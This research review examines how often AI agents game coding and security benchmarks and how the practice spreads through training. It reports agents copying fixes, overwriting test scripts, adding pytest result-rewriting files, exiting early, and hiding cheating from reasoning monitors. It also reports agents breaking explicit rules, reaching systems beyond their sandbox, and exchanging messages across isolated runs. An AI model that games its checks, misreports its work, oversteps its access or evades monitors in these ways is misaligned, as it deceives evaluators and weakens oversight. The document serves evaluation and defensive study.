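Rajan calls a task hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference solution on at least one input. This definition is broad, because some of these patches may be acceptable alternatives. The last column is stricter and counts only differences on cases the bug report describes. Rajan also read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found clear shortcuts on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%).

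The tests were the same, so the increase from 22.4% to 57.8% came from the attacker. Writing a wrong patch that passes takes skill, because it must satisfy the new tests without breaking the old ones. In the first run, at least one of Sonnet 5.5's patches passed on 32 tasks, and 28 of those tasks were hackable. None of its patches passed on the other 17, but this is weak evidence about whether a better programmer could have cheated there.

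The attacker's knowledge also matters. When Rajan withheld the excerpt of the reference solution, Sonnet 5.5 accidentally wrote the real fix in 28 of its 91 passing patches, one of which it had labeled "minimal true fix". For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes may be the correct one. The model may also have remembered some of the fixes from its training data.

How readily a model cheats also affects the rate. In the Terminal Wrench data, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, despite instructions to cheat. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it properly in only 38 of 2,163.

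The tests make just as much difference when the attacker stays the same. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack four benchmarks released in 2026, generally giving it one attempt per task without access to the tests and one with access. It found exploits on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, which the benchmark's maintainers had already spent 404 hours repairing. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Sonnet 5.5 also succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science.

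Rajan concludes that a hackability rate "describes the tests and the attacker together", and recommends naming the attacker and repeating the runs. A rate of 22.4% on its own could result from fairly good tests or a fairly weak attacker.

### Is Terminal-Bench 15% hackable or 100%?

The two figures largely count different things. The 15% comes from Zhong and colleagues' agents, which saw only the instructions and mostly found weaknesses in the tests for particular tasks. The 100% comes from Wang and colleagues' auditor, which read the grading code and attacked a step that all the tasks shared.

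*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* allows a more direct comparison because it tests the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with different attackers and amounts of information. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded before any repairs.

| Attacking model | Told to cheat | Given a publicly known exploit | Able to read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
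| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 37.3% to 95.1% once it could read the grader, so access to the grading code could explain most of the difference between the two audits. But Claude Opus 5 passed 87.3% of the tasks through shortcuts without seeing the grader.

The 15% figure is probably too low even for agents that see only the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the three models in the original audit, and here it reached more than twice that rate on its own. Part of the difference may be because the 102 tasks were ones that a weaker model could solve. But the same paper also reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the original three models that found 47 of the 89 tasks (53%) hackable. The paper does not explain why this is so much higher than the earlier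 count of 13.

A model that knows about a flaw in the harness cannot always exploit it. Zhong and colleagues described eight known exploits to Gemini 3.1 Pro and had it try each one on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. Replacing the download program worked in 31.9% of attempts. Running a background program that waited for the test script to arrive and then overwrote it worked in 87.3%. For every task, at least one of the eight exploits succeeded.

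The near-perfect rates apply to older versions of the benchmark. When Rajan asked Sonnet 5.5 to attack the harness of Terminal-Bench 4.1, the model's attempts to tamper with the test runner and the score file all failed. The one attack that worked disabled a check in the proof-checking program Lean, and it passed only one task.

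## How much have shortcuts raised scores in real evaluation runs?

Most of the hackability rates above came from models that researchers had told to cheat. Evaluators have also searched the records of ordinary runs, where nobody asked the agent to take a shortcut. The largest of these audits mostly found answer retrieval, where the agent looks up a published solution and submits it as its own.

### Fixes left in the project history

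Programmers store a project in git, a system that records each change as a "commit". For a time, some of SWE-bench's containers held later commits along with the code from before the fix. An agent could search those commits for its bug, read the developers' fix and copy it.

Programmers often read a project's history to learn why a line of code is there, but CAISI points out that nobody fixing a real bug can see how someone else later fixed it.

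The leftover commits inflated the first published score of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-source coding model. According to aicybr's blog review *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab, the model's developer, reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified after using outdated containers in which the model could read the later commits. IQuestLab then reran the evaluation in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

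The 5.2-point drop equals 26 of the 500 tasks. The old containers alone could account for all of it, but some may be chance, since an agent rarely passes exactly the same tasks twice. The two scores also don't show how many fixes the model copied.

On Hacker News, a member of the SWE-bench team called the leftover commits "simply a classic bug". The team had written code to remove them and believed it was enough, but it wasn't. They have since patched it, but the patch does not fix copies that people had already downloaded, and IQuestLab was not the only group with an old copy.

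### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Jain's audit, the source of the 63% figure for copied fixes, also used containers from before the patch. Jain wrote it for Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5.

The team had an auditing agent read 731 trajectories by Opus 4.8 Max, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the problem and everything Opus did, but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of the trajectories, Opus had found the developers' change or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project history.

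Some agents also found the hidden tests. One came across an online copy of SWE-bench that displayed them along with the reference solution. Another obtained the test files and wrote the exact error message they required into its code.

One agent went looking for an existing solution after trying to reproduce a bug in jq, a program for processing data. The benchmark's builders had made the agent's container after the bug was fixed, so the copy of jq installed there didn't have the bug, and the agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem.

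The team then built a stricter harness. It deletes the project history before the agent starts and restores it only for grading. It also blocks the internet, apart from approved sites that supply software packages. Both models scored much lower on SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 |

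These drops are large, but much smaller than you would expect from the 63%. If the audited trajectories are the ones behind the 87.1%, Opus passed about 637 tasks and copied the fix on about 400 of them. Failing it on all 400 would lower its score to 32%. In the strict harness it lost only about 100 passes, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those 400 tasks even when it couldn't copy the fix. It may have remembered some of the fixes from training, which restricting internet access can't prevent.

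The shortcut also distorted the comparison between the models. Opus led Composer by 12.4 points in the standard harness and by 19 in the strict one. Jain also lists scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, for 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Composer 2.5 ranks ninth in the standard harness and last in the strict one.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because Composer competes with Claude and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as the company's own CursorBench. But the audit also reflects badly on Composer, which had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study.

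Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models take this shortcut far more often, but the evidence comes mainly from Claude models. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark, while Opus 4.7 at its highest setting lost 4.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and Opus 4.8 lost 9.1. OpenAI's models do not follow this pattern. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and the newer GPT-5.5 lost 3.4.

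Almost all the copying came from the web or the project history, and each needs a separate fix. Other evaluators had already made both fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup without network access, where the group also deletes all project history after the date of the bug report.

### What CAISI found in its old transcripts

CAISI found far fewer unearned passes when it reviewed its past evaluations. Its staff used a language model to search the logs and then checked every apparent success by hand.

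One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions. The player has to break into a program or decode some data to find a secret string, the flag. Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterward, and some include the flag. CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 passed by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. None of the other models it checked had passed this way.

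On two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 passed after reading a newer version of the code. Claude Opus 4 looked at some later commits but never at the fix for its own task. Of all the models, o4-mini gained the most, adding one percentage point to its score from five unearned passes.

On CVE-Bench, the grader checks only the effect of an attack, not whether the agent used the intended security hole. In one task, the agent had to send a specially formed request to trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader scored this the same as the intended attack. Several models found ways around the intended hole, often on the same few of the 15 tasks, so they probably each discovered weaknesses specific to those tasks.

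Failed shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. Every model in CAISI's chart tried to guess a Cybench flag from the wording of the challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses were right. Other agents edited their practice copy of the server's code to make it easier to attack, which had no effect on the real target.

### Dreadnode's 22 models

In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues looked for similar behavior with Meerkat, a tool that groups related trajectories before a model examines them. They found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%). The highest estimate for Cybench is more than ten times that rate.

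It comes from the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models from seven developers the same 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. Each agent could run commands, and it also had tools for searching the web and opening pages. The team ran every model once on each challenge under three sets of instructions:

- The baseline instructions did not mention cheating.
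- The standard instructions told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, not to search online for the flag or solution, and not to read the flag from the evaluation's own files.
- The severe instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the right flag.

This produced 1,518 trajectories. A language model judged each one, a program searched it for suspicious commands, and people settled the remaining disagreements. The team excluded one set of 23 because Grok 4.20 had mostly stopped without trying.

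Under the baseline instructions, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, an average pass rate of 41.5%. The team found signs of cheating in 78 of those passes. The other 132 were clean, which gives what the team calls a solve rate of 26.1%. Every model cheated at least once except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which didn't pass any attempts.

Counting failures, the models tried to cheat on 167 attempts, and 161 of these involved a web search. Nearly all the cheating therefore depended on internet access.

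### Would the models have passed anyway?

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the pass rate and the solve rate to cheating. They describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. Their results under the other instructions suggest a smaller effect. The table shows clean passes out of all passes for five of the models and the whole group.

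| Model | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 19 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 7 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 9 | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 19 | 17 of 17 | 16 of 16 |
| Grok 4.20 | 2 of 5 | Excluded | 1 of 4 |
| All models | 132 of 210 | 174 of 204 | 174 of 185 |

Opus 4.8 cheated on 11 of its 19 baseline passes. When the instructions forbade cheating, it passed 20 challenges without cheating. It had evidently looked up answers it did not need, so its baseline score of 19 was close to what it could do honestly. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes to 9, so "fivefold" poorly describes how far its score overstated its ability.

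Across all 22 models, the solve rate rose from 26.1% at baseline to 34.4% under the severe instructions. The baseline pass rate of 41.5% is about 7 points above that 34.4%, which would make the inflation roughly half of the gap the team reports. This estimate assumes that the reviewers caught the cheating under the severe instructions, when a model had more reason to hide it. The figures for single models are also rough, since the team estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges by chance.

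Even under the severe instructions, eight models had at least one cheated pass, and in seven cases across all models, the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it. Cheating attempts involving web searches fell from 161 to 25, while attempts to find the flag in the agent's own working environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not tried this at baseline did so under the severe instructions.

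The rule against cheating mostly reduced it. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions redirected some of the cheating to other routes, which may be true of a few models, but an increase of five attempts in 506 is small compared with the fall in searches. An evaluator whose only safeguard is the rule still has to check those other routes.

### Who supplied the answers on Terminal-Bench?

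The people who submit an agent to a leaderboard sometimes give it the answers, deliberately or not.

At the end of March 2026, ForgeCode, a scaffold (or agent harness) around a model, led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with a score of 81.8%. Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat on 364 ForgeCode trajectories and found that the scaffold had supplied answers through AGENTS.md, a file of notes that coding agents read before they start work.

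On two tasks, the notes clearly contained the exact answer the grader wanted. According to one set of notes, an earlier run had failed because it gave the wrong name for a language model. The same notes included the right name, which the agent copied into its results file and then checked against those notes.

To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced the result of every trajectory that referred to AGENTS.md with the result from the next-best entry that used the same model. ForgeCode's score fell to 71.7%, which would have put it in 14th place. Two tasks out of 89 can account for only about 2 points of the 10-point drop. The rest comes from trajectories where the notes may have contained an answer, a hint or ordinary advice, so 71.7% could be too low.

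The benchmark's maintainers gave a different account in a notice on the Terminal-Bench website. They wrote that ForgeCode's agent starts each task by building an AGENTS.md file, and that in several cases it had downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. They changed the scores for those attempts to zero.

Stein and colleagues call it cheating by developers, who "covertly" passed answers to the model. The maintainers say the agent fetched the answers during the run, which is closer to the copying in Cursor's audit. The wording of the notes suggests that someone or something had seen the result of a graded run, but it doesn't show who put that information in the file. Stein and colleagues had only the parts of the files that appeared in the trajectories.

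The maintainers' notice contains no response from ForgeCode, but it does give two other companies' explanations:

- OpenBlock had changed the time limits in its entry for the first version of Terminal-Bench. It said it had not known this was against the rules, and it submitted a new entry. Later, its agent OB-1 turned out to contain encrypted solutions. The maintainers removed it, and the company apologized publicly.
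- QuantFlow's agent Pilot had uploaded each task's tests as part of its setup. The company said this was an accident that came from reusing its internal testing code. The maintainers removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to submit again.

The notice also set out a new policy that separates reward hacking from cheating. The maintainers call it "reward hacking" when a model exploits a loophole, most often by finding solutions online. They now score that attempt zero but keep the rest of the entry. They call it "cheating" when submitters change the benchmark to their advantage or give their agent information about particular tasks. They then remove the whole entry and decide case by case whether the organization may return.

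Submitters must now provide trajectories for all passing attempts. An agent will check them for reward hacking, and submitters can dispute its findings. ForgeCode is hard to classify under these rules, because the maintainers list it under cheating but gave it the penalty for reward hacking.

Answers hidden in one company's scaffold raise only that company's leaderboard score and are little evidence about the model inside the scaffold. If the model itself tends to look up answers, this can inflate the score of every entry that uses the model and gives it internet access.

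### From 0.7% to 62.8%

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published some of the first figures on how often agents cheat when nobody has asked them to. Kouremetis and colleagues cite its figures from June 2025, when OpenAI's o3 was among the leading models. Agents cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a general set of tasks, and in over 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, which is more than 40 times the HCAST rate.

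METR (2026) could not get a usable result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model took shortcuts. METR was measuring the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. On another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

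Counting such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. According to R&D World, METR also tried leaving them out, which gave 71 hours with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found frequent attempts to cheat, but knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported. All five models it tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat on hacking tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often than others. AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter more than its capability.

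The newest figures fit that view. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the results.

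| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

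Models from one company can differ as much as models from rival companies. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most runs, while its Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, but in Cursor's audit the later Claude models relied more on copied fixes than the earlier ones. Newer models do not consistently cheat more, and a company can apparently reduce cheating in its models.

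The small differences near the top of the table mean little, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, which means a single shortcut can decide a model's rank here too.

Gray Swan's rates also don't measure score inflation, because they include cases where an agent crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. That is a serious fault in an assistant, but it is different from raising a benchmark score. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

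### Why do the estimates disagree?

Cybench is the best place to look for an explanation, because three groups measured cheating on the same benchmark.

| Source | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes in which the agent found the flag or a walkthrough online | About 0.3% of all runs |
| Stein and colleagues | Passes in which the agent used public walkthroughs or overwrote tests | 3.4% of passes |
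| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with any sign of cheating, baseline instructions | 37.1% of passes |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Attempts to cheat, successful or not, baseline instructions | 33.0% of all runs |

Part of the difference arises because CAISI divided by all runs, including the many that failed, which makes its rate lower than a share of passes would be. Its logs also included many older models that never found an answer online. GPT-5 found answers online more often than o3, but an average across all the models doesn't show this.

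The definition of a cheated pass matters more. CAISI counted a run only if the agent had solved the challenge with what it found. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the agent had searched for the challenge or competition by name to find a solution, even if the search turned up nothing useful. They suggest their rates are higher partly because they included failed attempts. That could explain the 33.0% rate but not the 37.1% rate, which covers only passes.

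Whether a search breaks any rule is also debatable when the agent has a search tool and no instructions against using it. Kouremetis and colleagues describe the baseline models as free to use all their tools "without constraint". CAISI defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, so such a search is still cheating if the evaluator meant to measure hacking skill. The results under the severe instructions, where the models tried to cheat in 8.5% of runs, are better evidence of whether a model disobeys people.

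Evaluation setups also differ in which shortcuts they allow, and this affects what an audit finds. Dreadnode's agents had a search tool, and agents without internet access could not have made those 161 searches. On SWE-bench Pro, Cursor's auditor found copying from project history in 9% of Opus 4.8's trajectories, but Kouremetis and colleagues cite another audit, by the makers of DeepSWE, that attributed 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes to such copying. The two audits used different denominators and perhaps different versions of Opus. Agents may also turn to the history more often when they can't easily search the web.

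Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on how often models attempt shortcuts. Cursor's team saw more attempts when they told the model to keep working without stopping. METR also thinks the instructions in its test setup influence the rate of attempts.

An agent is likely to cheat more when it can't succeed honestly. Researchers have built coding tasks that are impossible to pass without a shortcut. Kouremetis and colleagues report that models cheated on over 85% of these tasks under loose instructions, but on as few as 1% under strict ones. AISI once set an impossible task by accident. The model persistently tried to get around it, even running code on an outside service to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

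Every audit misses some cases. CAISI and AISI both warn of this, and Dreadnode's judge tended to miss cheating in long trajectories until the team added a second check. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting shortcuts in the tasks and automatically recording whether an agent takes one. This reliably counts the use of planted shortcuts, but agents may treat them differently from those that benchmark builders leave by mistake.

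## How does one shortcut spread through training and between agents?

The models in these audits probably acquired some of their tendency to take shortcuts during training. AI companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the rewarded attempts more likely. The training tasks and graders resemble those in benchmarks and can have the same flaws. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training reinforces any behavior that satisfies the reward, "just as it would reinforce a real solution".

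Agents can also pick up shortcuts from each other without any training, by reading each other's code or messages.

### Why training favors wide reach

Suppose a company trains a model on 100 coding tasks. Every task runs its tests by calling the same function, which the model's code can overwrite with one that always reports success. In the first round, the model makes ten attempts at each task, or 1,000 in all, and overwrites the function in 1% of them. In the rest, it tries to solve the task and succeeds 20% of the time.

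All ten attempts that use the shortcut pass, as do 198 of the 990 honest attempts. The honest attempts earn far more reward in total, but their passes cover 100 different problems, so each honest solution earns a reward about twice, while the shortcut earns one ten times.

Suppose the next version of the model imitates the passing attempts and takes the shortcut as often as it appears in them. Its shortcut rate rises from 1% to 10 in 208, or 4.8%. Each further round multiplies the ratio of shortcut attempts to honest attempts by *r*/*h*, where *r* is the share of tasks the shortcut can pass and *h* is the success rate of honest work. Here the factor is 1/0.2, or 5. The table shows how often the model takes the shortcut when *r* is smaller and everything else stays the same.

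| Reach of the shortcut | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 1% | 4.8% | 20.2% | 55.8% | 86.3% |
| 50 tasks | 1% | 2.5% | 5.9% | 13.6% | 28.3% |
| 20 tasks | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 task | 1% | 0.05% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A shortcut spreads in this example only if it passes more often than honest work. Its advantage is therefore largest on hard tasks and shrinks as the model gets better at them. If honest work passes 80% of the time, even a shortcut that always passes grows by a factor of only 1.25 per round.

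The example leaves a lot out. Real training changes a model in small steps, and some honest habits, such as reading the error message first, also help on many tasks. A model that can tell which tasks have a flaw might learn a shortcut for just those tasks. A model that never tries the shortcut never gets a reward for it, so its rate of using the shortcut stays at zero no matter how many tasks the shortcut would work on.

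### Training runs where shortcuts took over

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes two tricks that spread across training environments while OpenAI was training a reasoning model on coding tasks. The model learned to end the program before the tests had run, or to make the test program skip them. Neither trick is specific to one task. The team could catch much of the cheating by having a second model read the first model's reasoning. When they also penalized the first model for what this monitor found, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

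Anthropic reported something similar later that year in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), which studied three general tricks. The model's code could exit early with a success code, return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with, or add a pytest file that rewrites the results, as in the SWE-bench exploit. After the model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also misbehaved in ways unrelated to passing tests.

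*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a failed attempt to prevent this wider misbehavior by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good values. The researchers used 103 coding problems on which either early exits or special-casing could earn the reward.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's three tricks on four smaller open models. They first gave the models synthetic documents about the testing environment, then trained each one with reinforcement learning for 500 steps on 1,461 programming-contest problems. The instructions during this training didn't mention cheating. The team also ran every program through a strict grader that blocked all three tricks, but its results didn't affect the reward.

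In all four models, the pass rate on the flawed grader rose above the pass rate on the strict one, and the three tricks explained most of the gap. Each model came to favor one trick. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly exited early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added the pytest file. All three tricks could pass every problem, so the number of problems a trick could pass doesn't explain these preferences. Perhaps each model settled on the trick it happened to try most often at the start.

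The strict grader could be exploited too, because none of the three repairs would stop a model from special-casing the tests. The Qwen models passed some problems on it, mainly in this way.

In a separate set of runs, Hu and colleagues described the tricks in the models' instructions, and some versions forbade using them. Forbidding the tricks delayed the cheating and made it less common, but all four models still learned to cheat.

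### How one percent of the examples can be enough

The models in that experiment had read about the tricks before reinforcement learning began. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can also first learn a shortcut from examples. In the paper's number puzzle, the model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It gets one file with the puzzle and another with the program that checks the answer, and it can edit both. The researchers do the arithmetic separately to tell whether the model really solved the puzzle.

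Eight models first went through reinforcement learning with no preparation. Only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though a single edit to the checking program would have let them pass every task.

The team then had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 sample attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of those, or fewer than 200. Models that had previously resisted cheating were first trained to imitate these examples and then went through the same reinforcement learning. Several began to cheat within 100 steps. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles, almost always by making the checking program return "true" whatever the answer. Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples but hardly cheated.

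Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had learned to cheat without examples, cheated on 60.7% of puzzles. It used a different trick, always changing the target to a number it could reach. An evaluator would count hundreds of cheated puzzles for each model, but nearly all of one model's unearned passes came from one method.

Developers commonly keep every attempt that passes the tests, and the wrong fixes in SWE-smith's released data got through the same kind of filter. If a company uses one flawed grader both to choose training examples and to reward the model, the grader can let the first few cheats into the examples and then reward the model for repeating them.

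Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Models trained on a higher share of cheating examples started to cheat earlier in reinforcement learning. The cheating also carried over to programming tests outside the puzzle, where the team counted programs that copied expected answers from the visible tests.

These are small models in an artificial setting. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two larger, closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero had much more reinforcement learning, and it cheated substantially more on the same tasks. Some other difference between the two models could explain this, but the result agrees with the training runs.

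### Did DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploit a bug in Lean?

A formal proof should be harder to fake than a test result, because a computer checks every step. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks the proof. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. During reinforcement learning, a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not.

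On PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from a university mathematics contest, the small model surprisingly solved 13 that the large one had not. Ren and colleagues described this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and credited a technique for handling the sizes of finite sets. They printed two of the proofs in their paper.

Lean users began to doubt those proofs within a day in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) had started. One commenter, Wang Jingting, pointed out that both proofs relied on "apply?", a command that searches Lean's library for a theorem that might help. If the search fails to finish the proof, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder called "sorry" and normally warns that the proof is incomplete.

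DeepSeek had used Lean 4.9.0, in which the warning sometimes failed to appear. Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that if a proof combined "apply?" with a jump between two levels of Lean's type system, Lean neither reported the gap nor sent the proof to the kernel. With no problem reported, DeepSeek's checking software accepted the proof. The technique that Ren and colleagues had credited was one way to produce the jump.

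Lean users traced at least three of DeepSeek's accepted proofs to this bug, two on PutnamBench and one on miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level contest problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) confirms all three. The miniF2F proof was in the half of the benchmark that DeepSeek used during training, so it did not affect the published test score. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which was in the software around the kernel, not the kernel itself.

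So the small model did pass several problems through one flaw. It is less clear how many of the 13 surprising solutions depended on it. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the flaw may explain why the small model beat the large one on problems about the sizes of sets. DeepSeek's own results make this plausible:

| How the model wrote the proof | 7-billion model | 671-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 23 | 16 |
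| After reasoning in words | 11 | 49 |

The table counts PutnamBench problems solved in up to 1,024 attempts each. The small model did better only when it wrote proofs directly, which is also how it had produced the 13 solutions. It solved fewer than half as many when it reasoned first, although reasoning helped the large model a lot.

A later audit found more false proofs from the same small model. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, checked which assumptions each accepted PutnamBench proof rested on. They threw out 8 proofs that depended on the placeholder when the model made 128 attempts per problem, and 19 when they used a search method that breaks each problem into steps. DeepSeek had reported only 10 to 15 solved problems for this model with 128 attempts per problem, so false proofs could make up a large share of its passes. But the setups differ,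 and Vamshi and Yang do not show that every false proof used the bug Rute described.

Rute writes that the model "learned" the trick, and rewarding a model for every accepted proof would tend to reinforce a trick that works. But the evidence that the model learned it in training is indirect. Comparing the small model's proofs from before and after reinforcement learning would help show whether training introduced the trick or made it more common.

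### Training runs where shortcuts did not spread

Faulty tests don't always corrupt a model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) specified the main analyses before collecting the data, then trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short Python problems. Half the runs used the original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs. The other half used a stricter set of about 105 per problem. Zhang kept everything else the same and ran each version five times with 400 training steps.

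The strict group scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than the other group on problems neither had trained on, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. Zhang scored both groups with the stricter kind of test, which if anything should have favored the group that had trained on it.

The weak tests rewarded incorrect programs. They raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, and about 48% of the passes that the stricter tests rejected came from programs with real errors. But these passes were about as common in the first training steps as in the last, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the largest group of wrong passes, all 55 wrong programs were different.

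Zhang's result does not contradict those from the training runs at OpenAI and Anthropic, because each of Zhang's weak tests accepted particular wrong answers to only one problem. A wrong answer about sorting a list earns no reward on a problem about dates, so the model had no shortcut it could carry from task to task. In the numerical example above, a shortcut that works on only one task soon disappears. Zhang's result is good evidence that isolated faulty tests do little harm in short training runs with small models, but it does not show what a flaw shared by all 250 problems would have done.

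The other two model families that Zhang tested gave similar results on the main comparison. All three had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is harder to reconcile with the idea that training readily finds shortcuts. The nonprofit research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions. It tried many versions of reinforcement learning, mostly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless their instructions told them to look for exploits.

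The narrow reach of each exploit may be part of the reason here too. There were 26 kinds of exploit, and each worked on fewer than 30 problems on average, or about 4% of the set. EleutherAI has a different explanation: Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. It trained several models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When nobody asked them to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, still exploited about 25% of the test problems, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. When asked to cheat, both exploited about 35%, so the Qwen model could find the exploits about as well but was less likely to use them unprompted.

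Both explanations could be right. The six models that ignored an easy exploit in the number puzzle show that passing many tests isn't enough to make a shortcut spread. A model also has to try the shortcut before training can reward it, and model families differ a lot in how readily they try one.

### One token scheme for every task

A shortcut can spread much faster when agents can tell each other about it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular security hole to get a secret token, or flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had done.

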